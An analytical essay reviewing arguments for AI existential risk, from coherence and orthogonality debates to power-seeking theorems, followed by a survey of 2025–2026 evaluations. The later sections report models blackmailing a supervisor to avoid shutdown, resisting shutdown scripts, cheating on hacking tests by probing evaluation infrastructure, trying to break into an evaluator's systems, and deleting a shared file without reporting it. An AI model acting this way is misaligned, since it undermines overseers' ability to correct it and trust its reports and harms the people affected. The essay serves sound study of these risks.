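Defenders of the coherence argument say that training would push AI systems towards coherence. Developers increasingly reward these systems for results, such as a program that runs or a proof that a computer can check. A system that liked going round in circles would score badly, and training would tend to remove the habit. This is a much better argument than the theorem alone, but unlike the theorem, it depends on how people choose to train AI and how well training works.

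Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that even if coherence does not guarantee goal-directed behaviour, there is some pressure towards it, because a system that is losing out by its own standards has a reason to change itself. In the later list of counterarguments, Grace is less sure where that pressure leads. A system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. Suppose it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now prefers apples to bananas and values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones but does not claim to know. How quickly any real system would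 become more coherent has to be tested by experiment.

### Goals without a theorem

Many people who expect goal-directed AI no longer rely on the axioms. MIRI instead argues that finishing a long project means steering round one obstacle after another. When Soares wrote *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, AI was still poor at large engineering projects and at writing long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. It also showed little behaviour that looked like wanting anything, and Soares claims that these are "more-or-less the same fact". Soares thinks the human case supports this, because people kept finding new ways to get a good meal even after they had hunted their usual prey to extinction.

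One reader of the essay objected that a system may be very good at working out which action would produce the most of X without wanting X. If asked about Y instead, it would work that out just as readily. A satnav, for example, plans a route to any address the driver enters, and does nothing to stop the driver from turning round and going home.

The usual reply is that somebody will connect the planner to something that acts. If a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step towards X and carries out each answer, the program and the model together pursue X, whether or not the model does so by itself. Having a person carry out the plan makes little difference if they can't understand it but follow it anyway. This reply is convincing about the combined system, but someone can still change the system's goal, as they can change a satnav's destination, unless the system has acquired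 a reason to prevent that.

Customers have an obvious reason to want a goal-directed AI. As Grace explains, an AI without goals may do almost the same mental work, but a person has to decide what the objective requires and ask for each piece. A goal-directed AI does that job too. Grace doubts, however, that customers will want a full utility maximiser. If systems close to that extreme tend to surprise their users, users will have a reason to buy less goal-directed ones. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's interests in unforeseen ways. The most profitable degree of goal-directedness may still be higher than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on other people, but nothing suggests that it is the maximum.

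### How much goal-directedness is enough?

Grace treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The extreme case is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever its utility function rates highest, given its beliefs. No physical system can be one, because the calculation is far too large. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything else that pushes towards a goal, including people.

A thermostat is near the weak end. A better one might also open and close the windows, and after many more improvements the system might buy research, influence public opinion and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace's "weak pseudo-agents" fall between these extremes. They make a result much more likely but do not look for new ways of bringing it about. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot made entirely of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy very well,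 but it would not discover a strange new way to tidy the house. It would also have no tendency to make itself a more consistent tidier, because none of its rules leads it to think about improving itself.

The argument for existential risk requires a system that is much more strongly goal-directed than the tidying robot. The system must take effective opportunities to advance its goal, even ones its designers never considered. Grace describes a future in which AI systems make films, direct traffic and try to maximise Walmart's profits. They plan and forecast, but they behave like someone doing a job, and do not consider manipulating everybody's brains to sell more groceries. Anyone who says that AI "will have goals" should specify which kind of system they mean.

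The AI agents of 2026 are far more capable than a thermostat, and some run for days without stopping. According to an account that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in a newsletter, the company Physical Superintelligence set a system to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and a proof-checking program accepted it. Its operators then gave it related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice.

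Systems that keep working towards a result for days exist, and people want them, which rules out the hopeful possibility that useful AI would mostly go on turning a single input into a single output. This also supports Soares's prediction that skill at long tasks and persistence would arrive together. But the operators chose the first problem and, after the system solved it, the next ones. We cannot learn from a three-day proof whether a system has any aim that outlasts its assignment, or whether it would resist a change of assignment. An AI could pursue any task relentlessly and still be indifferent to which task it is given. Deliberate tests and real incidents are better evidence on this point.

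### A sceptic reconsiders

One objection to talk of an AI's goals is that a machine doesn't want anything. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, once made this his main argument. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a January 2025 conversation with Yudkowsky, which the host never released. He argued then that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill everyone, and that it was far from clear that AI had any. He now classes such points as "layer-1" arguments, which occur to people when they first think about a subject and have well-known answers.

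Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* explains how Gowers now responds to the objection. Gowers defines a want as outward behaviour that one can reasonably regard as fulfilling aims that result from training, rather than as a felt urge. On that definition, Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%", and cites the agents that hacked Hugging Face. People already use the word this way about animals. They say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without first settling what the cat feels.

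The definition also answers a more technical form of the objection, that a computer only follows instructions and that any apparent goal is a product of its training. Gowers can accept both points, since a chess program can win even though it only follows instructions.

But the sceptic has given up less than "basically 100%" suggests. Cheung writes Gowers's estimate as a product of three probabilities:

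P(doom) = P(W) × P(K given W) × P(A given K and W)

Here W means that an AI has wants, K that one of those wants is for us to die, and A that the AI has the power to kill us. Setting P(W) to 1 leaves the product of the other two factors, which could be large or tiny. W is also defined so broadly that it covers an AI that wants to finish a proof by Thursday and, arguably, Grace's tidying robot. Gowers was right to drop the old objection, since whether machines have feelings is irrelevant to what they will do. The serious doubts are about which wants an AI will have and how far it will go to satisfy them.

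### Two senses of "intelligence"

An optimiser as the rationalists describe it keeps its goal however clever it becomes. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that this picture depends on using one word in two senses. They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning in between. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the human kind, only more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. An argument that switches meanings in this way is invalid, however true its premises. (Compare: all banks lend money, the land beside a river is a bank, so the land beside a river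 lends money.)

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes hard to believe. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a mind far better than ours at everything should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the AI would be so dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it has no information about anything outside the game. Suppose a Go-playing AI understood the wider world well enough to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

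The point about AlphaGo is weaker now, because developers built the general-purpose agents of 2026 mainly from language models, which start with a broad knowledge of the world. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* likewise argues that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, cannot become a general agent, because of differences between belief and desire in machines. That may well be true of AlphaZero, but the agents of 2026 did not have to develop from a system that only plays board games. The question about where the AI's insights would stop is still a good one.

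Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, and might sometimes do so, but it would have only its present goal as a standard for judging whether another would be better. If an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to care about ecosystems instead, it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep the goal it has.

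In exceptional cases, an optimiser can have reason to change its own goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and promises to provide and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. Obeying would result in more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

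Häggström treats the thoughts of the Go-playing AI in the same way. It can consider the proposition that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the proposition is false, and a more intelligent system is better at avoiding false beliefs. This reply fails if "bad" has a meaning that does not depend on anyone's goals, as moral realists believe, and Häggström admits that moral realism leaves the matter partly unsettled. Even if moral realism is true, the AI would have to care about the moral facts as well as know them.

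Häggström wins the argument about validity, because a planner that never questions its final goal could be both superintelligent and dangerous. His answer is weaker as a prediction. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a brilliant machine could not rise above paperclips, Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. That is true by definition, and it leaves open which of these goals a trained AI would have. Häggström considers it debatable whether people have final goals at all. He thinks they lack clear insight into what those goals are, so some try one aim after another and are easily swayed by outside influences. An AI trained on human writing and then on a long series of separate tasks might be just as unsettled. Müller and Cannon would then be right that it could change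 its mind, but the change might not benefit us.

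## Would almost any goal lead an AI to seek power?

According to the premise of instrumental convergence, survival, resources and control would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Bostrom and Omohundro defended this premise with examples. Other researchers have since tried to prove it, mostly by counting the goals for which it holds.

### A count of four outcomes

An AI can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of three others. Nobody knows how the AI ranks the four outcomes, so we treat every ranking as equally likely. Each outcome comes top in 6 of the 24 possible rankings, so the AI prefers shutdown in 6 and staying on in 18, or 3 in 4. If the AI could choose from 99 outcomes by staying on, the figure would be 99 in 100.

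The AI in this example has no wish to survive. It stays on because its favourite outcome probably lies on that side.

Swapping outcomes within a ranking gives the same answer, and is the method used in the theorems. If shutdown is at the top of a ranking, swapping it with A, B or C produces a ranking that favours staying on. Every ranking that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that favour staying on, and it shares none of them with any other ranking that favours shutdown.

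### The theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general versions of this count. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns every state a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever it is in that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

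They define power as the average ability to achieve goals. If V*(s, γ) is the most reward that an agent starting in state s can expect, then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where the average is over possible reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over being in s already. The fraction in front turns a total into a figure per step, since the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

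Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays off and collects the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there will choose the best one. The highest of three random numbers averages 3/4, so this agent's power is 3/4.

Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in a technical sense. They take a reward function and reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way, as with the 24 rankings. One option beats another "for most reward functions" (written ≥most) if, in every such family of reassignments, it wins at least as often as it loses. A tie satisfies this definition, but they also give conditions under which one option wins more often than it loses in some families.

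Two of their theorems are about keeping options open:

- **More options tend to mean more power.** POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ, provided that F(s) contains a copy of F(s′).
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′), and actions a and a′ are the only ways into the states they lead to, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ) for every γ.

F(s) is the set of futures open to an agent in state s, with each future recorded as how often the agent would visit each state. F(s, a) contains the futures that begin with action a, and P(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is optimal. One set contains a copy of another if the smaller set fits inside the larger after certain pairs of states exchange labels. The proof uses the swapping method again. For any rewards that make the smaller set more attractive, exchanging the labels gives rewards that make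 the larger set more attractive, so at least as many rewards favour the larger set.

Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues prove the result about shutdown differently. They consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so that only where it ends up matters. For any single state where the agent could stay for ever, most reward functions lead it to settle elsewhere if it can. Shutdown is one such state, and the agent cannot leave it, so settling elsewhere requires never being switched off. In Pac-Man, a ghost ends the game by catching the player, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other end points. Under most reward functions, the agent therefore does better by dodging the ghost, even though most of these functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

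Whether most goals would lead an agent to avoid being turned off depends heavily on how patient it is. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the reward for being off with the reward for its next moment of being on. If rewards were random, it would be equally likely to prefer either.

Gaining more power is not always optimal either. In one of their examples, one location gives access to three end states (a power of 3/4), while another gives access to two of those three (a power of 2/3). The more powerful location is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two shared end states, so going there is optimal for only a third of randomly chosen goals.

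Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Real systems see only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the requirement that agents act optimally. Their argument applies to decision procedures with a setting that someone can change, such as a goal. A procedure is "retargetable" if, for every setting that leads it to choose death, swaps like the ones above produce other settings that lead it to choose survival. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. A procedure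 that always chooses death is not retargetable. They suggest treating a whole training process as the procedure and the reward function as its setting. More capable training methods would probably be more retargetable, since developers want to use them for many tasks.

This makes the result much broader, but it also shows that "tends to seek power" can mean very little. A program that picks one of Pac-Man's possible endings at random also satisfies the definition, because more of the endings require staying alive, yet such a program is no cause for worry.

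Training rules out many of the reward functions that an agent could have as its goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study the goals that are left, which they call the training-compatible goal set. A goal is in the set if the agent's behaviour in every state it visited during training would be optimal for that goal. In CoinRun, a video game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

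Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where all the states ahead of it are ones it never met in training. Swapping the rewards of unfamiliar states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training record, so the swapping method still works within the set of compatible goals. Suppose the agent can reach n states to which it could keep returning, and is patient enough for those repeated visits to outweigh a single visit to the shutdown state. Then at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, this gives the same 3 in 4 as the first example.

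The calculation assumes that training gives the agent a goal, that no reward is negative, and that the goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for research into how likely they are to hold.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that arguments of this kind run together three claims:

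- **Goal Realization.** Some things, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the case for existential risk have mostly established Goal Realization, the claim that things like power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Their case requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that AI systems would be likely to pursue those things to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others to get more of something useful. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it,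 because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Proponents of the case for existential risk could try to fill the gap in their argument by claiming that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs everything. Known training failures, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open, involve very simple systems.

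The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad also gave this goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether it would do the same. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model need not read an instruction as literally as Russell's machine does. But GPT-4o is an old model, it was answering a question rather than carrying out a task, and an AI can know the right answer without being motivated by it. There is much better evidence in what newer agents have done when they could not get a result without breaking a rule.

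Thorstad challenges the theorems in three ways. In one challenge, which he calls "premise shifting", he objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which endangers humanity mainly when an AI is already pursuing something catastrophic. Turner and colleagues define an agent as having power when it is well placed to achieve its own goals, which could include saving the whales. Thorstad describes the theorems fairly but understates the importance of shutdown. Operators can fix a mildly wrong goal if the AI lets them switch it off and retrain it. If AI systems generally resisted, small mistakes would be much harder to correct.

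Thorstad's challenge of "motivational inertness" is that how an agent would act if its values were rearranged tells us little about how it will act with the values it has. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it does not make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime.

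### Dreamland

The remaining challenge concerns "threat durability", Thorstad's term for the idea that a real threat should not have an easy fix. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an AI might, for example, count sheep. The AI can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states, the result of the count in the first example is reversed.

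| What replaces "on" | Outcomes there | Outcomes if the AI stays on | Rankings that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shutdown | 1 | 3 | 3 in 4 |
| Dreamland | 12 | 3 | 1 in 5 |

By the same reasoning, most goals would now lead the AI to walk into Dreamland and stay there. It would even gain power in the technical sense, because the highest of 12 random numbers averages 12/13, or about 0.92, compared with 0.75 for an AI that stays on with three outcomes to choose from.

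Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems must either accept the result, in which case the danger has an easy solution, or reply that a clever AI would treat all sheep-counting states as essentially the same. If they give that reply, they can no longer rely on counting states, which was how they showed that AI would avoid shutdown.

The better reply is that the dangerous goals concern the outside world. An AI that wants paperclips would value all 12 states of Dreamland equally, since none contains any paperclips. This seems right, but it means we can't decide what counts as a separate outcome until we know roughly what the AI cares about. The reply also makes the theorem mostly unnecessary, leaving Omohundro's original observation that a chess robot can't play chess when it is off.

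### Random desires and kinds of power

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* keeps the random goals but changes the model. It uses decision theory to work out what an imaginary agent called Sia would tend to do if her desires were selected at random. Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more options later, but these biases don't guarantee what she will do.

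A simple example shows the bias against chance. If Sia can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin flip between them, the coin flip is never her favourite, because its value always lies between the values of A and B. Chance also affects the shutdown case. Suppose an AI that stays on gets one of its three outcomes at random instead of choosing. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, staying on is better than shutdown exactly half the time. The original 3 in 4 therefore depended on how much control the AI had over which outcome it got, as well as on the number of outcomes.

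In a forum discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow said that two of the biases can conflict. An action that opens up more choices is attractive because more plans begin with it, but it is also less predictable, and Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case. Gallow also concluded that we should not give Sia "better than even odds" of choosing what keeps her alive (quoted in Aaron Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026). Even the bias towards keeping desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

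Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He points out that the existing theorems make specific assumptions about the world. For example, an early model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares divides the world into regions and has the agent allocate resources among them. Tarsney's own model requires only an expected-utility maximiser that faces a series of choices. He measures the agent's power by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about.

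If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Tarsney also has a stronger result, for a position that extends the agent's options in every direction. From there, the agent can improve on the best lottery available in the less powerful position by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will therefore choose the more powerful position, and will even run a small risk to get there. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to providing this kind of power.

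Real choices usually close some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will prefer. With four possible outcomes, his example works like this:

| Position | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
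| Rule out any one outcome; the others get 1/3 each | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise any one outcome to 1/2; the others get 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Choose any outcome with certainty | 1 | 1 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to be able to rule out an outcome, while one that is hard to please wants to make a single outcome more likely. Which of these abilities counts as more power depends on the agent's goals. Absolute power, in the last row, is at least as good as the alternatives for both agents.

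For this reason Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts an AI's behaviour better when the AI has a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict very little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and closes off other good options. Even near-absolute power might not tempt an AI that already expects to do well. The easy-to-please agent in the table gets the maximum score just by ruling out the one bad outcome, so it has no reason to take risks for more power.

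An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, they compete for power, at least in part, but Tarsney leaves the conditions for this to future work. He adds that anyone worried about catastrophe does not need precise odds, because a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be enough to justify the worry.

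### Do more resources always help?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare the action with. Comparing it with doing nothing fails, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to succeed, as in Sharadin's example of a job applicant who will get the post unless they chase it up. Sharadin concludes that we always have to compare an action with a particular alternative.

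How frightening a reason is depends on the alternative. Whatever a man wants, unless he wants to die, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. This is alarming only if those are his only options. Similarly, nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. It would be frightening if nearly any goal also gave it a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million, and someone whose goal is to be middle-class has a reason to avoid getting $1 million.

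Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips is an obvious counterexample. Some goals, such as calculating digits of pi, also have no natural limit. Sharadin replies that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. Pursuing them is difficult and can fail disastrously, so seeking moderate resources may be the better choice even for an AI with an open-ended goal.

This is a good answer for people and for today's AI systems. But Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar cheque suggests that the distinction between having power and pursuing it matters less as power becomes easier to get. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power supports the same conclusion. On both accounts, the strength of instrumental convergence depends on how easily an AI could gain power, so the objection from the limits of optimisers bears on it directly.

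Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. On that view, a bigger budget does not by itself promote counting sand, because it leaves the same number of grains uncounted. This is a weak objection to Bostrom, because the view would also imply that buying a train ticket does nothing to promote a trip to London, and Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with a view about probability.

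### If goals come from training

Developers do not choose an AI's goal at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments that assume they do to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. That argument ignores natural selection, which keeps small improvements and builds on them. Developers likewise start from human data and existing AI systems, so the number of possible hostile minds does not measure how likely they are to build one. Gyges goes too far in accusing MIRI of making this mistake throughout its work, since MIRI also has an argument about how training works. But the criticism applies to anyone who treats the results about random goals as forecasts.

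| Conclusion | If training shapes the goal |
|---|---|
| 3 in 4 random rankings favour staying on | No longer a probability for any real AI |
| Turner and colleagues: keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions | Still true, but a poor guide to any one AI |
| Krakovna and Kramar: most training-compatible goals avoid shutdown | Depends on how much training leaves open |
| Gallow: no better than even odds of choosing survival | No longer a probability either |
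| Tarsney: power that adds options in every direction is always attractive | Survives for expected-utility maximisers that care only about outcomes |
| Thorstad: usefulness does not imply catastrophic pursuit | Survives |
| Sharadin: many goals need only moderate resources | Survives, but the goals that matter are the ones developers train |

Without the assumption that an AI's goals are random, there is less reason for reassurance as well as less reason for alarm. Neither Gallow's even odds on survival nor the 3 in 4 figure is a forecast. Sharadin asks for evidence that most possible goals are open-ended, but the goals that developers train AIs to pursue matter far more. A company that wants an AI to increase its profits or speed up its research is giving it a goal with no obvious stopping point.

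Krakovna and Kramar come closest to dealing with training. Their central observation, that a training record cannot by itself settle what an AI values in situations it has never met, is correct. But a neural network treats new situations like the familiar ones they resemble, rather than assigning each a value separately and at random, which is why it can do anything useful with new inputs. Their proof also requires that the AI never met the shutdown state in training. Developers can train an AI to accept shutdown in thousands of varied situations, and freely exchanging rewards would then be inconsistent with the training record. Experiments are needed to find out whether this training would carry over to a situation where the AI could actually prevent its own shutdown.

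Training might also favour power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an AI with a broad misaligned goal would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would strengthen the misaligned goal behind it. Once the AI noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. This argument doesn't depend on goals being drawn at random, but it does assume the AI already has a misaligned goal, so it better explains how such a goal could survive training than why it would arise.

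Clark avoids assumptions about how common different goals are. Suppose an AI would have a 90 per cent chance of achieving its goal if left alone, but there is a 10 per cent chance that people will switch it off first. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so removing the risk of shutdown would raise that chance by up to 9 percentage points. The same calculation applies to any goal that requires the AI to keep running, if the AI regards the goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. It does not apply to an AI with the kind of gaps in its preferences that Thornley describes.

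According to Clark, even a sincere concern for human welfare would not remove the incentive. An AI that wanted people to flourish could not achieve this by killing them, but it could make sure that the few people able to switch it off never wanted to. Clark concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. In the example, an AI would leave its off switch alone if tampering with it lost it more than 9 points, or if training had given it a strong enough dislike of deceiving its operators.

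## What have AI systems done so far that bears on the argument?

According to Clark's calculation, an AI has a reason to tamper with its off switch unless training has made it sufficiently unwilling to. Only tests and real events can show what training has done, and by December 2026 there were many of both. Most bear on premise 4, that present training does not reliably produce the intended goal, and premise 5, that AI systems will seek access, resources and survival as means to other things.

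The same misbehaviour can have quite different causes, and three explanations come up again and again.

- **A means to a task.** The system breaks a rule because doing so helps it finish the job. It should do this more often when it can't succeed honestly, and stop when it has nothing to gain.
- **Imitation.** The system learned from human writing, including a lot of fiction about rogue machines, and continues the kind of story it seems to be in. It should then play the part even when that does nothing for its task.
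- **Plain error.** The system has misread its instructions or its situation. It should stop once somebody corrects the mistake.

### Blackmail and shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic put its own and other developers' models to work in a fictional company, with access to the company's email. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Claude 4 inferred from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) covers 16 models and gives a blackmail rate of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic also says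 that it knew of no such case in real use.

The obvious criticism is that the setting was contrived. The emails contained a threat, a secret and little else of interest, so blackmail was easy to guess as the next step. Anthropic acknowledged this problem. It also found that Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was about 55 per cent in runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 7 per cent in runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test. That counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. But Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

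Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a broader complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, read human motives into the animals and often lacked proper controls. This criticism is fair when a case rests on one vivid blackmail letter, but it has less force against experiments that change one thing at a time.

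Thorstad describes the best-known shutdown experiment, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models requested one by one. Partway through, the models received a notice that their next request would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it managed to answer more problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

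Thorstad is not surprised, because the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. Adding an instruction to comply cut the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if that interrupted its work left the rate at 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three models that they could comply by continuing to request problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

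A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more when told that. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that AI systems protect themselves as premise 5 predicts, and most of its results seem to come from a conflict between two instructions. Grok 4's 67 per cent is harder to explain this way, because the instruction was fairly clear by then.

### Cheating under clear instructions

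Most of the 2026 tests measure cheating, which researchers also call reward hacking. A system cheats when it passes a task in a way that the people who set it forbade or never intended. Cheating bears on premise 4 for the same reason as the boat that circled for points.

In the tests reported in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not end it, which suggests that misunderstanding does not explain all of it. The tests used 22 models and 23 hacking exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. Each model attempted each exercise under three prompts, making 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0 per cent when the prompt did not mention cheating and 8.5 per cent under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

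So a lack of clear instructions explains at most about three-quarters of the cheating in this test. It may explain less, because the warning also attached a penalty to cheating. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. Kouremetis reports that this prompt made four models cheat more, but with only 23 runs per model for each prompt, a small rise could easily be chance.

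The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ran from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear trend with capability and concludes that the details of training matter a good deal. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, though AISI allows that some may have misunderstood the rules. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

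The differences between models are much larger in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Some of this may be carelessness. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

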